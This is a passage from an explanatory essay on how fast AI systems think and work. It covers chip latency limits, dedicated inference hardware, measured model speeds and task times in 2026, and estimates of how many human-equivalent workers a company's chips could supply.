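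Why, then, did companies not offer such speeds? Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, took up this question with a model of the delays between chips. When several chips share a multiplication, they have to exchange partial results before the next one can begin. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the time per token is

T = L · r · 2t(√N − 1) + W / (N · B)

L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, t the delay between neighboring chips, N the number of chips, W the size of the weights and B the memory speed of each chip. The first term is the time chips spend on exchanges, which grows with the number of chips. The second is the time needed to read the weights, which shrinks as more chips share them. Beyond some number of chips, adding more makes the model slower.

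OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers and 350 gigabytes of weights at 16-bit precision. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond. On 42 H100s, reading the weights takes 2.5 milliseconds and the exchanges take 4.2, for a total of 6.7 milliseconds, or 148 tokens per second. With 84 chips, the reading time falls by half but the exchanges take 6.3 milliseconds, and the speed drops to about 133 tokens per second. No amount of money can push GPT-3 past 148 tokens per second on this hardware, under these assumptions. The same formula gives these limits for other models:

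| Model | Number of H100s | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 173 | 56 |

Commercial speeds in 2024 fit the estimates reasonably well. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached about 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 150 for Llama 3 70B. Techniques that reduce the number of passes can raise the limits. With speculative decoding, a more detailed version of the estimation model gives a limit of 106 tokens per second for GPT-4.

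Erdil's results for successive chips also show that serial speed depends little on raw computing power. The peak rate of Nvidia's best chip rose about eightfold from the V100 to the H100, from 125 trillion to about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, but the maximum speed of Llama 3 70B rose only from 105 to 152 tokens per second. According to Epoch AI's summary, delays in the network between chips are a critical bottleneck.

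Memory would also slow down a simulated brain. A hundred trillion synapses at two bytes each would take up 200 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 2,500 H100s. Each chip takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, so one step would take this cluster longer than the 5 to 10 milliseconds a neuron takes. Dividing the synapses among 250,000 chips would reduce the reading time to about a quarter of a millisecond, not counting communication between chips. A program that read only the synapses of neurons that had just fired would read far less data, but one engineer in the discussion under Erdil's essay noted that ordinary AI chips gain little from such irregular patterns. These limits are a problem for the supplement's statement that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster on computing hardware that already existed in 2025, because even if the statement is true of transistors, it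 does not follow for existing AI chips.

### Dedicated chips and the speed of light

A chip designed for one model can avoid most of the time that general-purpose chips spend fetching weights from memory, and some companies now sell access to hardware that avoids some of it. Willison (2024) reports in *Cerebras Inference* that Cerebras makes a chip 57 times the size of an H100, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Cerebras reported 969 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, about eight times the maximum for H100s in Erdil's detailed model.

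The startup Taalas has gone further by building the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of a chip. It reports 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, nearly 18 times Erdil's limit for a model of that size. In a test for CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026), a reporter got 15,000 to 16,000 on ordinary questions. The chip has about 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, and can run only this small model from 2024. Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that Taalas stores each weight in 3 or 6 bits to save space. Even at 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes 59 microseconds, or 59,000 cycles of a one-gigahertz clock.

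The chip supports a reply that an AI accelerator engineer made to Erdil in 2024. An H100 has about 560,000 multipliers and reuses them for different parts of a model. A machine could instead have one multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion connections, which would take about 310,000 times as much silicon. The engineer calculated that this machine would be one to two million times faster than the brain if its multipliers ran at the H100's clock speed and the brain's circuits ran at one or two kilohertz.

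The counterargument in the same discussion was that distance limits clock speed. A network with as many connections as a brain, perhaps 10¹⁵, would need about two billion times the area of an H100, or roughly two square kilometers of silicon. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometer, so a clock signal could cross the machine only about 300,000 times per second. This would make the machine 300 times faster than a one-kilohertz brain, or less if signals had to cross it several times per step.

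The engineer answered that such a machine would consist of perhaps 10,000 chips joined by optical links, rather than one chip with one clock. Each layer would have its own cluster of chips, so a signal would usually travel only to the next cluster. This layout helps, but not enough to restore the factor of a million. Suppose the network has 187 layers, the number the engineer used for a fast human reaction. If the layers share the two square kilometers equally, each is a square about 100 meters wide. Light needs a third of a microsecond to cross one layer and about 65 microseconds to cross them all, while a brain that takes a millisecond per layer needs 187 milliseconds, so the machine is at most about 3,000 times faster. The engineer's own estimate included only one meter of cable along the whole route.

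Stacking the silicon in three dimensions would shorten the distances, though it would also make the machine harder to cool. The machine could also be much smaller if the network had fewer connections or if several connections shared a multiplier, though sharing would make it slower. Over the same distance, the machine's signals are still more than a million times faster than the brain's, because a signal in a wire moves at more than half the speed of light. Sandberg (2018), in a review of the consequences of faster computing, found that computation is still far from its physical speed limits but communication has already reached them, so signals can arrive much sooner only if their paths are shorter.

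### A ceiling, a forecast and a description

People use the transistor argument to support three claims: that physics would allow a machine to think thousands of times faster than a person, that future AI systems will do so, and that present systems already do. Yudkowsky and Soares present their figure as support for the first claim. Much of the dispute arose because Erdil was criticizing the third, which people often defend with the same numbers.

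The argument supports the claim about physics, though not the exact factor. Nothing about transistors or wires limits a machine to the pace of neurons, and the serial steps in a simple model neuron would fit easily within the 1,000 that the argument allows. Energy does not seem to rule out running faster than neurons either. Another participant in the 2024 discussion compared power densities, about 1,000 watts per cubic centimeter in a processor against 0.01 in the brain. The participant argued that this difference leaves room for a huge increase in speed, but the comparison ignores how much energy each operation takes. On Erdil's estimate, an H100 uses 700 watts to do the same arithmetic that the brain does with 20. If the energy per operation stayed the same, running that arithmetic 10,000 times faster would take seven megawatts. That would be expensive for a single mind, but large data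 centers already use much more.

Clock speed is not evidence that present AI systems think faster. The H100 and the Taalas chip both use transistors that switch billions of times per second, yet Taalas reports nearly 18 times the speed that Erdil calculated for 11 H100s sharing a model of the same size. To describe a present system, one has to measure how fast it writes and how good the result is. At 17,000 tokens per second, the Taalas chip produces about 765,000 words per minute, 2,000 times the rate that Steinhardt uses for human thought. But CNX Software's reporter warned that a model this small does not always answer correctly, and got only an outline after asking it for a 100-page book. Similarly, Erdil says GPT-4 wrote more slowly than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but could be said to think faster on hard tasks.

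A forecast also needs assumptions about how future AI systems will work and what their operators will pay for. Fast components don't guarantee that a machine will be fast when it first reaches human ability. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played chess about as well as the world champion, but it needed a supercomputer. Erdil points out that chess programs on ordinary computers could match top players only with vastly more time than their opponents. The programs became stronger and faster later, as hardware and software improved.

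Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* makes a more detailed case for faster AI in the future. It combines shorter reasoning, smaller models, hard-wired weights and better cooling, and suggests that a programming task that took 1,500 milliseconds might eventually take 10. That would be a 150-fold gain over hardware that was already unusually fast. Some of the advances it relies on, including hard-wired weights, already exist, but others are very optimistic, such as a clock speed of 100 GHz, more than ten times the 2012 record set with liquid-nitrogen cooling.

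One participant in the 2024 discussion defended the more modest forecast that AI will eventually do every part of founding a company 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except where it has to wait for other people. Erdil said he would probably agree that some system could reach such speeds on any given task, given enough computing power. But he expected the gain to come from greater throughput or better software, and considered the ratio of clock speed to firing rate irrelevant. Operators may also use faster hardware to get better answers instead of quicker ones. By a rule of thumb in Erdil's 2025 paper, the minimum time per token grows with the square root of a model's size, so it is ten times longer for a model 100 times larger. Operators could therefore use all of a tenfold improvement in hardware speed to run a larger model that writes no faster than the old one.

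## How fast language models write and finish tasks

How fast a language model writes depends largely on how quickly its chips can read the weights from memory for each forward pass. How long it takes to finish a task also depends on how many tokens it writes, which can differ severalfold between models of similar ability.

### Why writing is slower than reading

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the timing for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In the example, each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token answer.

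The chips process the prompt first. The model handles all 8,000 tokens in parallel, so the chips fetch the weights only once for the whole prompt. For every token, the model stores some intermediate results, called keys and values, in a cache so that it can use them for later tokens without recomputing them.

Chips can calculate with one layer's weights while they fetch the next layer's. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of the two jobs:

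t = max(t_compute, t_data)

Kimi K2.6 takes up half a byte per weight, or 500 gigabytes in total, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second. One full fetch takes at least

500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 ms

The arithmetic for the prompt takes about one millisecond, which is close to the time the chips need to fetch the weights. If ten users send prompts at once, the arithmetic takes ten times as long, but the chips still fetch the weights only once. Reading speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate.

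When the model writes, each fetch yields only one token for the user. The fetch still takes 0.87 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that token takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

If fetching the weights were the only delay, the model could write about 1,150 tokens per second. Real systems are much slower. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same design, and the theoretical speeds were on average five times too high. The formulas fitted best when the memory achieved 30% of its rated speed and each pass lost another 5 milliseconds to communication, scheduling and similar overheads. The time per token is then

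0.87 ms ÷ 0.3 + 5 ms ≈ 7.9 ms

This comes to about 127 tokens per second. The fixed delay now takes up most of the time per token, so doubling the memory speed would raise the rate only to about 155.

A single user with the whole rack could get somewhat faster output. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 32 billion, or 16 gigabytes. When about a hundred people share the rack, their tokens need different weights, so the chips fetch nearly the whole model. For a single user, fetching 16 gigabytes takes about a tenth of a millisecond even at 30% efficiency, so the 5-millisecond delay would limit output to just under 200 tokens per second. This estimate is at least plausible, since vLLM, an open-source project for running models, reports 163 tokens per second for one user of Qwen 3.5 397B, which has fewer than half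 as many weights as Kimi K2.6.

### Serving many users at once

Operators rarely give a whole rack to one person, because one fetch of the weights can serve the next token of everyone in the batch. Each further user adds only a little arithmetic and about 280 megabytes of cache to fetch. Epoch AI's formulas and fitted values, which also put arithmetic at 65% of its rated speed, give roughly these results:

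| Users at once | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 ms | 124 | 12,400 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 ms | 105 | 105,000 |
| 4,000 | 14 ms | 70 | 280,000 |
| 10,000 | 28 ms | 36 | 360,000 |

Going from 100 users to 1,000 cuts each user's speed by 15% but raises total output more than eightfold. Going from 4,000 to 10,000 halves each user's speed and raises total output by only about a quarter. By that point, the chips are calculating almost all the time, partly because they use otherwise idle arithmetic capacity to read the next users' prompts, so additional users mostly take capacity from one another.

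The speed a customer sees is therefore partly a business decision. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users will accept. It estimates that at this speed per user, one rack using speculative decoding can produce 400,000 tokens per second, enough for about 11,000 people at once.

Long texts make sharing slower. At 128,000 tokens, one user's cache grows to about 4.5 gigabytes, so the caches of 110 users take as long to fetch as the entire model. Agents often work with texts of this length. For *AgentX*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) collected 393 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and replayed them on different chips. In the runs with the model DeepSeek V4, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 tokens of output. Most of the input repeats earlier turns of the same session, so the chips can usually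 take it from the cache. If the operator has cleared the cache to make room for other users, the chips have to process all the input again.

Operators also have to balance the speed of writing against the wait for the first token. When a chip stops to read a new prompt, it pauses the answers it is writing for other users. Quilici and colleagues describe a change to SGLang, another open-source program for running models, that makes the chips do some writing between prompts. The change raised output by 141% and shortened the longest gaps between tokens by 97%, but it also raised the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Both waits are far longer than in most production systems for agents, which start nine out of ten answers within 0.2 to 5 seconds.

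Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft tokens, so the main model produces more tokens each time its weights are fetched from memory. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple writing speed at a given batch size, which would raise the 124 tokens per second in the table to about 370. Total output grows less, by a factor of about 1.6 to 2, because drafting doesn't shorten the time spent reading prompts. The gain disappears once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, because checking the drafts takes extra arithmetic. Speculative decoding and larger batches therefore compete for the same spare arithmetic capacity.

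### Speeds measured in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* gives speeds from the firm's own tests of the services that developers pay to use. The ranges below, from early November 2026, cover each model's effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. The last column converts the speeds to words, at three-quarters of a word per token, and compares them with 380 words per minute, which forecasters of AI labor use as the rate of human thought.

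| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50–67 | 6–8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54–70 | 6–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77–94 | 9–11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89–99 | 11–12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 156–235 | 18–28 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 140 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 187 |

The fastest models are not the most capable ones. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, on which the best score at the time was 60. Every model that scored 50 or more, at any setting with a measured speed, wrote between 51 and 139 tokens per second. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL reached 428 tokens per second but scored 14, and Mercury 2.5 and Celeris-1 had no score.

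Speed figures from different dates may not be comparable. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI found 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it warned that such speeds vary substantially over time. As of late November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defined output speed as total output tokens divided by total request time, including the wait before the first token. By that measure, the firm's page on *GPT-6 Astra* lists 45 to 49 tokens per second.

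Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per token. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a standard speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, and a similar fast mode that would reach about 130 tokens per second. Fast mode has become much cheaper. In February 2026, Anthropic's cost six times the standard rate, according to prices listed by Willison.

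Chips designed for low latency can run models even faster, though mostly weaker models. In March 2026, *AI Model Comparison* (2026), from the comparison site AI := Driven, listed 538 tokens per second for GLM 4.7 on Cerebras hardware, which keeps a model's weights on the chip. That is about 64 times the human rate. The site also listed 965 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. These figures are less reliable than those of Artificial Analysis, but they fit the explanation that fetching weights is the main limit on speed for ordinary chips.

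### Comparing the rate of text

The human rate of 380 words per minute is about 8.4 tokens per second. The leading models in the table write at 6 to 12 times that rate, which is around the bottom of the 10 to 100 times human speed in Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Paid fast modes reach perhaps 15 to 20 times the human rate.

The gap is far wider for reading. An average adult takes 25 minutes to read a prompt of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words. Even if queueing and other delays stretched the model's few milliseconds of work to a full second, it would still read 1,500 times faster than a person. The model's speed advantage is therefore much larger for finding one clause in a long contract than for a task that requires a long chain of reasoning.

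Reasoning tokens account for most of the wait at high effort settings. In Artificial Analysis's early November test, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting took 348 seconds to begin its answer and about 7 more to write it. At its lowest setting, it began in under 3 seconds. A model that writes tokens faster can take longer to answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting wrote 235 tokens per second, more than twice as many as Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, but its full answer took more than ten times as long. Haiku generated far more reasoning first, so it took 280 seconds to start its answer, while Gemini took 18. Gemini also scored higher on the Intelligence Index, 58 against 36.

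### Comparing the time per task

A fairer test is how long a model and a person take over the same piece of work. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a human programmer an hour. If a model writes v tokens per second and needs n tokens for an hour of human work, its advantage in speed is

speedup = 3,600 · v ÷ n

At 100 tokens per second, the model writes 100,000 tokens in 17 minutes, so it is 3.6 times faster than the programmer. If the task takes a million tokens, the model needs 2.8 hours and is almost three times slower. The two would take equally long at 360,000 tokens, or at 180,000 if the model wrote 50 tokens per second, which is closer to GPT-6 Astra's speed.

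The model's speed advantage shrinks because it writes much more than the person is assumed to think. At 380 words per minute, an hour of human thought comes to about 30,000 tokens, and GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many. A model that writes 12 times faster than a person thinks, but needs 12 times as many tokens, takes just as long to finish.

Part of this difference may come from how people count human thought. Korba's rate for inner speech expanded into full sentences is 4,000 words per minute, or about 320,000 tokens per hour, which is within GPT-5's range. This expanded count may be the better match because language models have to write out many of the intermediate steps that people can leave unspoken. By that count, a person thinks at 89 tokens per second, about as fast as Gemini 4 Carbon writes.

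The ratio also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than one would expect from a human translator's thinking time. A model can translate in close to a single pass through the text, so it keeps its full advantage in writing speed. Debugging a program, by contrast, involves wrong guesses, and the model uses tokens on each one.

Results from 2026 show how little token speed reveals about elapsed time. Late in November, Artificial Analysis gave these figures for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks in its Intelligence Index:

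| Effort setting | Score | Tokens per second | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 49 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 46 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 48 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 47 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 45 | 19.2 |

The model's writing speed hardly changes across effort settings, but the time per task grows sixfold because the model writes about five times as many tokens. Each added minute also gains fewer points at higher settings. Moving from low to medium effort adds 9 points and 3.5 minutes, while moving from extra high to maximum adds 2 points and almost 10 minutes.

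Models of equal ability can differ by nearly as much. In September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place in an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task at its highest setting and Fable used 78,000. In November, both wrote about 70 tokens per second. At that speed, Astra would have needed under 7 minutes for the average task and Fable almost 19.

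New models don't always finish sooner than old ones. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, published by The Decoder, reports that Opus 5 took more than 36 minutes per task at its highest setting on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, while Opus 4.8 took 24. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Intelligence Index in late November, took 41.5 minutes per task at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis. This was more than twice as long as GPT-6 Astra took, though Fable scored 8 points higher. Developers evidently use some of their efficiency gains for longer reasoning.

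Other tests show clear gains in speed. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used framework for building websites, compared 17 models on coding tasks, running each model 63 times. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both succeeded in 58 runs, but Fable's median run took 5.4 minutes and Opus's took 9.7. The previous Fable model took 6.8 minutes and succeeded in 57 runs. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates an ordinary computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI simulated the delays to get these times, so customers may see different ones.

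All these results compare models with one another. METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, compares them with people in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures software tasks by how long they take human experts. It says that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans, though this varies by model, task and setup. That agrees with the favorable end of the estimate for GPT-5 and is far below the hundredfold or thousandfold advantages that people infer from hardware. OpenAI likewise says that GPT-6 Astra can do many time-consuming everyday tasks "faster than you can", but it has an interest in saying so and doesn't say how much faster.

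METR's best-known number, the 50% time horizon, measures how difficult a task a model can handle, not how fast it works. It is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. If a task takes a human two hours, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish it in 20 minutes or in three hours.

### Tools, failed attempts and working hours

Agents spend part of their time waiting for test suites to run, web pages to load and file searches to finish, and a faster model does not shorten these waits. Artificial Analysis calculates its time per task by dividing output tokens by output speed, so its figures exclude them. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra's average task at maximum effort also involved 10 minutes of waiting for tools. The total would be 29.2 minutes, and a mode that wrote 2.5 times faster would cut it to 17.7 minutes, making the whole task only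 1.65 times faster.

Models that use their tools less often spend less time waiting for them. In a test based on real office work, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. If each turn ended with a ten-second wait, this would add 4 minutes per task for Astra and 10 for Fable.

Failed attempts add to the time an agent needs to finish a task. If an agent succeeds with probability p and each attempt takes t minutes, the expected time to a success is t ÷ p, provided that the attempts are independent and someone notices each failure immediately. On OSWorld 2.0, counting failed attempts raises the time from 40 minutes to 55 for GPT-6 Astra and from 75 to 114 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In practice, an agent that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again, so the formula underestimates the time for hard tasks.

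Checking can cost more than the attempt itself. Imagine that a task takes a person an hour, an agent attempts it in 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, and the person needs 15 minutes to check each result. The expected time is

(10 + 15) ÷ 0.5 = 50 minutes

An agent that works six times faster has saved the person's project 10 minutes. The person gains more time than that, because they spend only 30 of those 50 minutes checking and can use the other 20 for other work.

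Language models fail most often on large projects. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index, a set of projects like those companies give to freelancers, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. On the remaining projects, its speed cannot be meaningfully compared with a freelancer's because it never produced acceptable work.

Working hours shift the comparison back in the agent's favor. An agent can work all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so an agent that took as long as the employee on every task would still finish 4.2 times as much in a week. If it started a 16-hour job in the afternoon, it would finish the next morning, while the employee would need two working days. The extra hours don't speed up a half-hour task, but they matter more as agents take on longer work. Anthropic says that in its own tests, Fable 5.2 ran loosely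 defined engineering projects for days.

People who use agents don't have to wait for one task to finish before starting another. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many software developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates studies that measure productivity by the time each task takes. If a developer runs four agents at once and each needs an hour, the developer gets four results in that hour.

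## How many human workers a stock of chips could equal

A company with enough chips can run many AI agents at once, and forecasters often express that capacity as a number of human-equivalent workers. One such worker is the AI capacity needed to do as much as one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated for Epoch AI that OpenAI's chips could supply about 7 million of these workers. Other conversion methods give estimates from about 100,000 to 80 million for the same chips.

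### What OpenAI's chips could produce

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total computing capacity in fall 2025 equaled about 1.1 million H100 chips. About 44% of this, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, ran finished models, and the rest went to training and experiments. Chips rarely reach their peak rate when running models, so Epoch AI assumed they achieved 5% to 30% of it, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP per day.

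GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably used 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, or 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP per day by these figures gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens per day. Epoch AI also estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages per day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for software that uses the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens per day.

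Epoch AI took some reassurance from the roughly 35 trillion tokens per day that Google's models were processing. That figure is weaker support than it seems, because it may include input tokens, whereas the 19 trillion are tokens that GPT-5 writes. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that a newer total from Google very likely included the tokens that models read.

Nineteen trillion tokens per day is 220 million per second. If each instance writes 50 tokens per second, an average of 4.4 million instances are running at any moment. Converting that count into human workers requires a further assumption about how much work a person does.

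### Dividing by the computing power of a brain

The oldest conversion divides the chips' computing rate by the brain's. Since the brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, researchers must estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to match it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treats it as a device that checks a million points for edges or motion ten times per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes

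10⁶ points × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions/s

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina by volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. This scaling is the weak step, because scaling by number of neurons instead would give only 10¹². By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000.

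Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the most weight to a method that counts the signals between cells:

10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1–1 spikes/s × 1–100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The lowest value, one FLOP per spike, assumes that a spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. The highest value allows for complications, such as a synapse's channels opening and closing over several milliseconds. A computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. Depending on their detail, models of firing need between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, so 10¹¹ neurons again require 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects that learning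 would fit within the same range and that the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals, would add little.

Many earlier estimates multiplied the same quantities but assumed that neurons fire far more often, in some cases 100 times per second. Carlsmith considers this too high because spikes use a lot of energy. A 2003 calculation found that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

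The other methods are less direct. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the work, Carlsmith describes an estimate based on image recognition. A small artificial network needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures per second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because people recognize images better than the network does, and assumes the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up".

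Physics suggests a looser upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain would take more than this, but does not consider the argument conclusive, because the brain may not work through operations that resemble FLOP.

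### Why the estimates differ so much

Carlsmith's range spans a factor of ten thousand because it allows a factor of ten for the number of synapses, ten for the firing rate and a hundred for the computation per spike, and these factors multiply.

Estimates also depend on what the computer has to keep track of. Carlsmith counts computation only when a spike arrives. If a program instead updated every synapse a thousand times per second, as some brain simulations do, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Another group trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The figure could be lower if groups of neurons carry much the same information, since modeling every cell may then be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive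 than those for a higher one.

Researchers also ask different questions. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at various levels of detail. Their figures run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows individual molecules. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, reports that participants in a workshop on emulation found three levels most plausible, which need 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith asks only how much computing would be enough to do the tasks a brain does, which a machine could do without copying most of the biology. The arithmetic behind the emulation figures is also rough. Carlsmith points out that the inputs for the 10¹⁸ level multiply to 10¹⁹.

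Nobody can yet test any of these numbers by building a working brain. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had made a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10%. At 10¹⁵, OpenAI's chips could run

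10²⁵ FLOP/day ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 s/day) ≈ 116,000 brains

The result moves in exact proportion to the estimate for the brain:

| Brain's computing rate | Source of the figure | Brains running all day |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 11.6 million |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, treating instructions as FLOP | 1.2 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 116,000 |
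| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's range | 1,160 |
| 10¹⁸ | Lowest of the three emulation levels | 116 |
| 10²⁵ | Highest of the three emulation levels | 0.00001 |

All these counts leave out memory. The synapses of one simulated brain would fill the memory of about 2,500 H100s, so OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could hold only about 190 such brains, no matter how fast the chips are. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data quickly enough. The estimates therefore cover only the arithmetic a brain-like system might need, and a cluster that can do that much arithmetic may still be unable to run one.

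### Dividing by human thinking

A second conversion compares text with text. At 380 words per minute, the forecasters' usual figure for human thought, a person gets through about 182,000 words in eight hours, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing OpenAI's output by this gives

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This estimate treats one token from GPT-5 as worth one token of human thought, though Epoch AI doubts that the equivalence is so simple. The result also depends heavily on the assumed speed of human thought. At 160 words per minute, the pace of narration, the same output would equal the output of about 190 million people. At the 4,000 words per minute that Korba obtained by expanding inner speech into full sentences, it would equal that of about 7 million.

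The brain method and the thinking method give such different results because GPT-5 does much less arithmetic than the brain supposedly does. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 uses about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so writing at the pace of human thought takes about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more than 200 times higher. Thinking may require far less than that estimate. But a brain also sees, moves a body and learns while it thinks, and the thinking method doesn't count any of that work.

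### Dividing by the tokens a task takes

A third conversion uses the number of tokens needed to complete a piece of work. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of a programmer's work, so an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would then be enough to do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

This method comes closest to what an employer would want to know, because it measures how many tokens a model needs to complete a task. Its main weakness is that the tasks come from software, where tests can show whether the result works. The estimate would be higher for translators, because GPT-5 uses relatively few tokens for translation. Failed attempts lower the estimate because they also use tokens.

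Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites a study in which agents spent eight hours on AI research problems. An average run produced about 499,000 output tokens, which would make OpenAI's capacity equal to 38 million workers, a little outside Epoch AI's range. But the agents also read 29 million tokens per run, nearly 60 for every token they wrote, so counting only output ignores much of the work the chips may have to do.

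Milkweed's own conversion compares the price of model use with the price of renting chips. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of skilled labor. That is roughly $6 per hour of labor, which was half the price of renting an H100 for an hour, so one chip could do the work of two people at a time. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of 960,000 people at any moment, or of 2.9 million people if the chips cover three eight-hour shifts. The true number is probably higher, because the price of model use also includes the developer's profit and costs other than chips.

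### The combined estimate and its odd comparison

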